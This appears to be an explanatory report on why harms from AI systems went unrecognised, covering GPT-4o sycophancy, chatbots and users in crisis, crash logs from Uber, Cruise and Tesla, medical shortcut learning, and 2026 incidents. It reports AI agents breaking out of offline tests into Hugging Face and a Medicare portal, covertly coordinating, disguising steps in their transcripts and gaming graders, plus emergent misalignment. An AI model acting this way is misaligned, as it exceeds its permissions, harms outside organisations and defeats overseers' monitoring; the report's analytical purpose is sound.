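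The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it repeated the mistake in the training. OpenAI tested the model by asking users whether they approved of it, when users' approval had already helped to shape it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found the same problem in feedback on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average.

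OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, four days after the release began, it started restoring the old version, which took about another day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

#### What could OpenAI have known?

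OpenAI probably could not have predicted how strongly the changes would interact. Nobody can calculate that from a network's learned numbers, and training often produces results that developers don't expect. But OpenAI could have measured sycophancy in the finished model. The company had discussed the risk for some time, its published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy, and researchers had shown by 2023 that training on human feedback can encourage it.

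A simple test would have been to give the old and new versions 500 questions in which the user states a false belief or a bad plan, and count how often each version agreed. If the old version had agreed 50 times and the new one 150 times, the difference would have been too large to attribute to chance. The lack of such a test is an example of what Bajaj calls incidental blindness.

Removing either kind of opacity might therefore have prevented the episode. Engineers might have seen the shift before release if they could have read the network. A sycophancy test would have revealed it without anyone reading the network and would have taken much less work. OpenAI has since added one.

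The lag was so short because flattery is easy to see. Millions of people noticed it in their own conversations and could post examples. But when a chatbot encourages a user's delusion, the user may not see anything wrong, and people around him may never see the conversation.

### Chatbots and users in distress

The first harms to become public were individual deaths. Sewell Setzer III, 14, had used a companion chatbot from Character.AI, and Adam Raine, 16, had used ChatGPT. Both families sued. The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both statements could be true, in which case OpenAI's systems had recorded that Adam was in danger and no person acted on it.

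In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that ranged from addiction and delusions to suicide. The following month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards. Several states have since sued OpenAI, according to UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers’ mental health*, and in November 2026 a child's parents sued Google over a psychological crisis that they blame on its Gemini chatbot.

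Lawsuits and news stories cannot show how common such harm is. Suppose reporters find 50 people who became psychotic while using a chatbot with 800 million weekly users. Many more than 50 people in a group that large would become psychotic without any chatbot, but the 50 could also be a tiny fraction of the real cases. Estimating the rate requires dividing the number of users who show signs of psychosis by the total number of users, and only the provider has both numbers.

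#### OpenAI's count

OpenAI released such figures in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

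The groups overlap, so their sizes cannot be added together. OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation, had mental health experts review its definitions, and used software to search real conversations for matches. It calls the results initial estimates that "may change materially".

Rare conditions are hard to count this way. Suppose 300 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. The software flags all 300, but it also wrongly flags 1 in 2,500 of the others, or about 400 people. The estimate is then 700 people, or 0.07 percent, and more than half of them are false alarms. The true share could also be higher than the estimate if the software misses many people who write in euphemisms. OpenAI acknowledges that it had to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but does not say how many false alarms there were.

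Even a perfect count would show only how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many became worse because of it. OpenAI points out that some people in any large population are in distress. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to follow similar people who do and don't use chatbots and compare how many in each group are hospitalized. OpenAI has the conversations but generally doesn't know what happened to the people afterwards.

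The same post reports that in more than 1,000 test conversations about mental health, the version of GPT-5 released in August 2025 met OpenAI's standard 27 percent of the time, and the October version 92 percent. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so 27 percent is not the rate in ordinary use. It also wrote both the standard and the test. But the low first score suggests that earlier testing had missed a good deal. The company said only then that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

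#### What users' own records show

Researchers without access to a provider's data have to ask users to share their own. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is based on chat logs collected from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label the messages for 28 kinds of content, such as a user's delusional belief or a chatbot's claim to be conscious.

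The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 percent of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21 percent. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 percent. Conversations also tended to go on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both talk longer and write such messages.

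The researchers also checked all 133 messages that the language model had flagged as showing violent thoughts, and only 82 did. False alarms should make up an even larger share of flagged messages among ordinary users, because so few of their messages contain such thoughts. This is another reason to treat OpenAI's percentages with caution.

A sample of 19 people who came forward because of harm can show in detail what went wrong, but not how often it happens. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or with its data, could analyze 1.5 million Claude conversations. They found that fewer than 1 in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. But they saw single conversations, not the months of exchanges that Moore and colleagues could read, and they usually could not tell what users did afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* therefore reports the potential for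 harm rather than actual harm.

Doctors have another part of the evidence. Moore and colleagues mention a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but the review did not include the patients' conversations. Combining the three kinds of evidence would require patients' consent and strong privacy protection. Moore and colleagues ask companies to give independent researchers anonymized data on harmful events, including borderline cases that did not end badly.

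#### Would a readable model have helped?

OpenAI was researching emotional reliance by April 2025. If it had counted users in distress then and published the result, the public would have had the figures about six months earlier, even if no one could interpret the model's internals at all. Organizational opacity explains that part of the delay. Whether chatbots make psychosis or suicide more common overall is still unsettled, so that claim has no date of recognition yet.

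Model opacity matters more with chatbots than it did with Meta's surveys. A chatbot can refer a user to a crisis line and then encourage his delusion several hundred messages later. Engineers cannot tell from inspecting the network which conversations will end that way, so they have to test examples, and they will miss failures they did not think to test for. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test for behavior linked to delusions, uses long conversations because existing collections of ordinary chats do not capture how vulnerable people use chatbots. If engineers could read the network, OpenAI might have found some of these failures before release. It would still have needed its usage records to find out how many people were at risk, and the public would still have depended on OpenAI to publish those records.

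## What difference did logs make when vehicles and AI agents caused damage?

The harms from feeds and chatbots built up slowly and often out of sight, but when a car hits a pedestrian or an intruder breaks into a company's computers, someone usually notices quickly. People still have to find out what the system did, and sometimes whose system it was. For that they need a log, the record a system makes as it runs.

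### What a useful log contains

Suppose a delivery robot drives into a parked stroller. If its log records only its movements, an investigator can see that it didn't brake but can't tell why. The camera may have been dirty, the software may have classified the stroller as a shadow, or the brakes may have failed. To find out which happened, the investigator needs the camera images, the software's classification, the command it sent to the brakes, and accurate timestamps to put the steps in order. If she doesn't know which version of the software was running, she may test a newer one and find nothing wrong.

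AI agents need much the same kind of log. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by running commands and using other software.

| Part of the log | Self-driving car | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera, radar and laser readings | The task and everything the agent read |
| Internal classifications | The label and predicted path of each object | The reasoning the model wrote out before it acted |
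| Actions | Steering, braking and warnings | Commands, messages and changes to files |
| Times | Fractions of a second before impact | One clock for all the machines involved |
| Version | The driving software in use | The model, its instructions and the active safeguards |

A model's written reasoning is only a rough equivalent of a car's classifications. The car's software uses its classifications to calculate its next move, whereas a model's written reasoning may leave out something that affected its actions.

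### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, reconstructs the last seconds from data that Uber supplied. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

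| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
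| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Whenever its label for Herzberg changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It then usually treated her as stationary. If a label lasted long enough, the software treated her as traveling along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It therefore never predicted that she would walk across the car's path.

The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. After that second, the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, so the software only sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

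With the recorded speeds, one can estimate when the car could still have stopped. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 meters per second squared. Ignoring the time the brakes take to build up:

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × braking)

At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was traveling at 19.9 meters per second. It needed 19.9² / 14, or about 28 meters, to stop, and was still about 50 meters from the point of impact. At 1.2 seconds, it needed about 27 meters and had only about 22. Correct labels and predictions as late as 2.6 seconds before impact would probably have been enough to avoid the crash.

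Investigators could work all this out even though the perception system was machine-learned. Engineers had written the rules that turned its labels into predictions and braking, so investigators could use the labels and rules to explain why the car did not stop. They did not need to know why the system produced the label "vehicle" at one moment and "bicycle" at another.

Recorded data also let companies test what other software would have done. Uber told the NTSB that its newer software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). Volvo, which made the car, simulated how its own emergency braking would have performed. That braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Across 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed its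 sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

The investigators also checked the records against one another. Speeds in Uber's data matched those in Volvo's separate recorders. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road, said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes. A streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the drive.

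The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly. A camera inside the car filmed her looking down 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Uber said managers checked such videos at random, but it could not document how often. She had completed the same route 73 times before in self-driving mode. If she had looked away as often on those drives, someone watching a few of the videos could have noticed the danger before the fatal crash.

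People knew about the death almost immediately, so the log did not affect how soon they recognized the harm. The log did make it possible to explain the death, although the final report took 20 months.

### Cruise and the missing sentence

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and moved the car toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet.

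Cruise had the video and the car's data, and its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. More than 100 employees knew before the company met federal regulators that day, according to a January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging at the meeting. They had planned to show the video instead, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to the federal road-safety regulator.

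California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it received the full video on October 13. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and the public learned about the dragging that day, 22 days after the crash.

In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission and, in September, $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration for incomplete reports under its crash-reporting order. In November, it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million. Cruise already had the records and had looked at them, so the delay came almost entirely from late and incomplete notice. Cruise could have told regulators what they needed to know in one sentence on October 3.

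### Tesla's crash data

Regulators eventually got the recording in the Cruise case from the company, but the people suing Tesla over a 2019 crash had to recover the recording from the wrecked car.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

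The car had recorded the moments before the crash and sent the recording to Tesla within minutes. When Benavides's family and Angulo sued and asked for the recording, Tesla said it did not have the data. In 2024, an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered a copy from the car's computer, along with evidence that Tesla had received the original. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of concealing the data, but Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything deliberately. Either way, the plaintiffs spent about five years without the best record of what the car had detected.

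In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla has said it will appeal. Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash because he was pressing the accelerator and not watching the road.

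Without the data, the plaintiffs could not properly test Tesla's account, although the data did not settle how much of the blame belonged to the company. A better understanding of Autopilot's neural networks would not have replaced the missing recording.

### The AI agents of 2026

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had gained access to other organizations' computers during training or testing.

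| Incident | When it happened | Company found out | Company told those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 | July 16 (break-in); July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | Late September |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | From April | — | — | July 30 |
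| Google's test | May | — | — | September |

#### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they communicated with one another, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Dubach, a blogger who summarizes the company's timeline, writes that the agents entered its main systems on July 11 and that Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13. The company announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 events from a log of actions and times, but could not tell from the log which model was behind them (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging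 Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

The evidence was split between OpenAI and Hugging Face. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies then compared their evidence. OpenAI had found login details that its agents had taken, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face already had that name by July 17, comparing records then could have identified the culprit three days sooner.

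OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting access to the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the same kind of test that later led to the break-in. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after another alert, responders found that someone had taken control of an internal service shared by the agents. They shut the service down and fixed the flaws they had found. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

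OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. OpenAI could have stopped the tests on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, without understanding why the agents behaved as they did. Its staff had read enough of the records to connect the alert to the agents.

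#### What the transcripts explained

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

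That was far too much for Wijk and colleagues to read in their six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. The agents made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The main model used was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had given them a misleading picture.

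The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers assessed, agents had disguised some of their steps, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its own graders and monitors see. The two reports may cover different logs or different attempts. Either way, when an agent can change its own transcript, it is important to keep a second record that the agent cannot alter, much as Volvo's recorders provided a check on Uber's.

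Even so, the written reasoning showed things that a list of actions could not. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be finding out what it could do. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned task. Both accounts can be true, but only people who could read the reasoning could learn that the agents had recognized this.

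OpenAI also found a likely reason why agents looked for other ways to succeed. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, and some were probably impossible. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

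OpenAI then reviewed old training records, which had also gone unread. It found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more common while it trained the main model involved, and that training had sometimes rewarded both. The model had often described what it was doing in its written reasoning, but OpenAI established the trend only after the break-in.

The records did not settle why the agents went to Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers, although as far as the researchers know, OpenAI had not included such a check. This uncertainty may come partly from model opacity, but it did not delay anyone in notifying Hugging Face.

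The outside review concentrated on July 7 to 13 and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its handling of the incident. The researchers saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI replaced the shared service and cleared the first message board. OpenAI says it preserved the old service's storage, so the earlier messages may still exist. The company could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report, though the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Outsiders have examined what the agents did, but they did not review OpenAI's response, so the public account of the missed warnings comes mainly from the company.

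According to The Decoder, METR thinks future investigations should also find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts first.

#### The Medicare portal

On June 18, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

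OpenAI already had a record of the Medicare breach, but nobody had looked at it. The company learned of the breach while reviewing past incidents after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released in the Australian parliament, reports that the review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12 but did not tell the government until September 10.

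The government found out 84 days after the breach. Up to 55 of those days passed before OpenAI read its own records, and at least 29 more passed before it reported what it found. Understanding the model perfectly would not have shortened the second period, because OpenAI already knew enough to warn the government.

The notice was easy to miss. OpenAI emailed it to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. It arrived at 2:42 a.m., and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on September 19.

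In September, Services Australia staff went through the agency's own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI said. The released documents describe no internal alert in June, so these logs also seem to have gone unread until someone told staff where to look.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and said that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". OpenAI could have done this in August by telling the government which portal was affected and sending the technical details later. That would have let staff take the portal offline about a month earlier.

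#### Tests at Anthropic, Google and outside firms

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Google confirmed in September that an incident had occurred during a test in May. These delays of up to about four months look similar to the Medicare case, but the dates alone don't show whether the companies lacked records, had not read them, or had read them and waited.

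A misconfigured test can make records more likely to go unread, because a reviewer who believes that an agent had no internet access has little reason to search its transcript for damage to outsiders. OpenAI describes a case in which the security firm Irregular was testing OpenAI's models in an environment that was supposed to be offline, but a configuration error let the models reach the internet. In another case, Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given OpenAI's models internet access to make a test more realistic.

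When an outside organization runs the test, it may have the network records while the developer knows more about the model. Someone has to be responsible for combining the records with the developer's knowledge, as OpenAI and Hugging Face had to do in July.

### Would better monitoring have been enough?

OpenAI estimates that its current automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it when it already knew what to look for, and new incidents may look different.

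An earlier alert may not have changed much, since staff had received one on June 27 and let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, the most serious alerts go to staff on duty around the clock, who no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they stop a test. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This procedure could limit the damage, but it would not by itself have informed the Australian government any sooner. OpenAI waited another four weeks after its security team had documented the breach. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and support laws that require companies to report breaches.

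More than 100 people at Cruise knew what had happened, but regulators still did not get a plain account. A log shortens the delay in recognizing harm only if someone is required to read it and to tell the people who need to know.

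## When did the model's own workings hide the harm?

In most of the cases so far, people could have recognized the harm without understanding the model. The best evidence for model opacity comes from cases where researchers had the model and its data but still could not easily see what was wrong. These include a pneumonia study from the 1990s, networks that read X-rays, and recent experiments with language models. None is a documented public harm like Robodebt, because researchers found the problems in studies, sometimes before anyone had used the model on patients.

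### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large healthcare project trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, a network had an area under the curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project nevertheless refused to try the networks on real patients.

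The researchers had also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, the project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

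Suppose 1,000 people with asthma catch pneumonia, and 50 of them die in intensive care, whereas 200 would have died at home. A model trained on the hospital records predicts a death rate of only 5 percent for such patients, well below the average of about 11 percent, and classifies them as safe to treat at home. If doctors follow that classification for another 1,000 such patients, 150 more will die than would have died in intensive care.

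The usual accuracy test would not reveal this danger. Researchers test a model on patients they held back from training, but the ones with asthma had also gone to intensive care. Their death rate would be about 5 percent, as the model predicted. A network that had learned the dangerous rule would therefore score better than one that had not.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the rule too. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home.

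Caruana and colleagues later returned to the records of 14,199 of the project's patients. They trained a readable model on 9,847 of them and tested it on the other 4,352. The model adds up a separate contribution for each of 46 facts about the patient and for 10 pairs of facts:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

A doctor can look at each f as a graph. The graph for age is flat until 50 and climbs steeply from about 66. The model had an area under the curve of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846), which combines many decision trees. It had learned the asthma rule again, but anyone could remove the rule by redrawing one graph. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons.

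The 1990s researchers had not noticed those two patterns, although they had readable models of their own. A readable model therefore helps only if someone checks whether every part of it makes sense. The researchers could also have partly inspected the neural networks by changing one characteristic at a time and comparing the scores, as journalists did with Rotterdam's welfare model. That method would have worked for asthma. They could have tried all 46 facts, but trying all 1,035 pairs would have been much more work, and doctors would still have had to judge the results.

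Even so, this is the clearest example of what interpretability can do, because interpretability exposed the danger before any patient was hurt. The counterfactual test gives no recognition lag here, since no harm occurred. If hospitals had used a neural network, they would have learned about the rule only after patients died at home, and only if someone had separately counted deaths among patients with asthma.

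A model can also be dangerous for one purpose and correct for another. Caruana (2022) considers the pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under existing care. It needs repair before doctors use it to decide who gets that care.

### Networks that recognized the hospital

X-ray networks are harder to test in this way. Researchers can switch the asthma entry in a patient's record on and off, but these networks commonly receive an X-ray as a grid of about 50,000 pixels, none of which means anything on its own.

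In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an area under the curve of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

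The researchers traced much of the first score to a difference between the hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and about 1 percent of those from the NIH, so a network could do well just by recognizing where an X-ray came from. About 91 percent of the X-rays with pneumonia were from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of those without it were from the NIH. In a random pair of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, ranking by hospital alone gives the right order about 73 percent of the time (0.91 × 0.80). In about a quarter of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and a guess is right half the time. A network that recognized only the hospital would therefore score about 0.86.

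Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken, and it was correct for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

The researchers tested whether pneumonia-detection networks used this by building equal-sized training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

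| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Area under the curve, same hospitals | Area under the curve, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the more accurate the network appeared and the worse it did at other hospitals. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia, but the trend is what one would expect if the network had learned to recognize hospitals.

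An even more extreme version appeared during the pandemic, when developers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. Every difference between the sources therefore also separated patients with COVID-19 from those without it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020; published 2021). It lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Much simpler models did no better there, so choosing a smaller network would not have solved the problem.

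The researchers then looked for the reason by mapping which regions of the X-rays most affected the network's output. The maps highlighted the lungs in some X-rays, but also the left-right markers, the image edges and the shoulders. When the researchers swapped the markers between X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19, the predictions shifted accordingly, and more than they did when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size.

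#### Did testing elsewhere make the networks' workings irrelevant?

Both studies exposed the failure by comparing predictions with diagnoses at another hospital, much as researchers at Michigan Medicine did with Epic's sepsis model. People could find out that the network did badly in Indiana without reading its millions of learned numbers. They needed X-rays from somewhere else, which is a problem of data access, and model opacity mainly delayed the explanation for the failure.

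But some shortcuts work at every hospital. A collapsed lung is often treated with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube. Because hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the network could pass a test at any of them and still miss patients who had just arrived in the emergency room and had no tube yet, who most need a diagnosis. As with asthma, the prediction would rest on a result of treatment rather than on the disease itself. Outcome data could reveal this fault only if someone separated the patients with tubes from those without. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can also recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray at new hospitals, so even the half of the performance that remained was partly due to shortcuts.

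These studies document a risk rather than harm to particular patients. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of imaging models fit for clinical use, and shortcuts were a major reason. Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

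### Do newer medical models still take shortcuts?

Developers now often start with a foundation model, a large network already trained on many images, and adapt it to a particular task. De Jong and colleagues tested ten such models for examining tissue samples in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), researchers could predict a sample's medical center with 93 to 99 percent accuracy for all but one of the models. Samples from the same center also tended to cause classification errors. A later evaluation of 20 models found that those trained on more data were usually more robust, but none was fully robust. Correcting for differences in tissue stains and between centers did not eliminate the errors.

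The problem extends beyond tissue samples. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026), a study of brain scans, mentions results in which models could perfectly identify which dataset a recording of the brain's electrical activity came from.

But a model can contain information about the hospital without using it to make a diagnosis. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that removed most of the hospital information from one tissue model. The area under the curve fell from 0.948 to 0.579 for identifying the hospital, but only from 0.982 to 0.961 for identifying disease, so that model's diagnoses seem to have depended little on the hospital. Removing such information can also make a model worse, because some hospitals do treat sicker patients.

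Models that combine images with text have a different shortcut, which is to answer questions about an image without using it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave leading models from late 2025 questions about images but left out the images without telling the models. The models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on average across six standard tests. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions must explain some of that, but not all. The researchers trained a small text-only model on the questions from a set of chest X-rays, and it learned what right answers tend to look like. On new questions, it beat the leading models, and it beat human radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

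The models also described the missing images in detail. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent scans and skin photos, it reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported a normal result or declined to diagnose. If a patient's photo failed to upload, a doctor could receive a confident and alarming diagnosis based on no image. Reading the model's written reasoning would not reveal the error, because it describes the imaginary image in the same way as a real one.

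Removing the image is still an easy test, and it works even on a model whose workings are completely unreadable. Models don't all fail it in the same way. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found that models generally did better than chance on 175 questions that clinicians had judged unanswerable without the image, but GPT-4o scored only 3.4 percent because it often refused to answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a set of 1,000 questions with fewer clues in the text for *MedQA-MM* (2026), and accuracy from the text alone fell to about 5 percent. They caution that shortcuts in a test don't prove that models never use the images.

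### When narrow training changes everything else

Two laboratory results from 2025 show how training can change a language model in ways its developers would not think to check. The developers may have nothing like a missing image or a second hospital to suggest a test.

The first example is emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, sometimes praising the idea that AI should enslave humans. It gave harmful answers about 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent.

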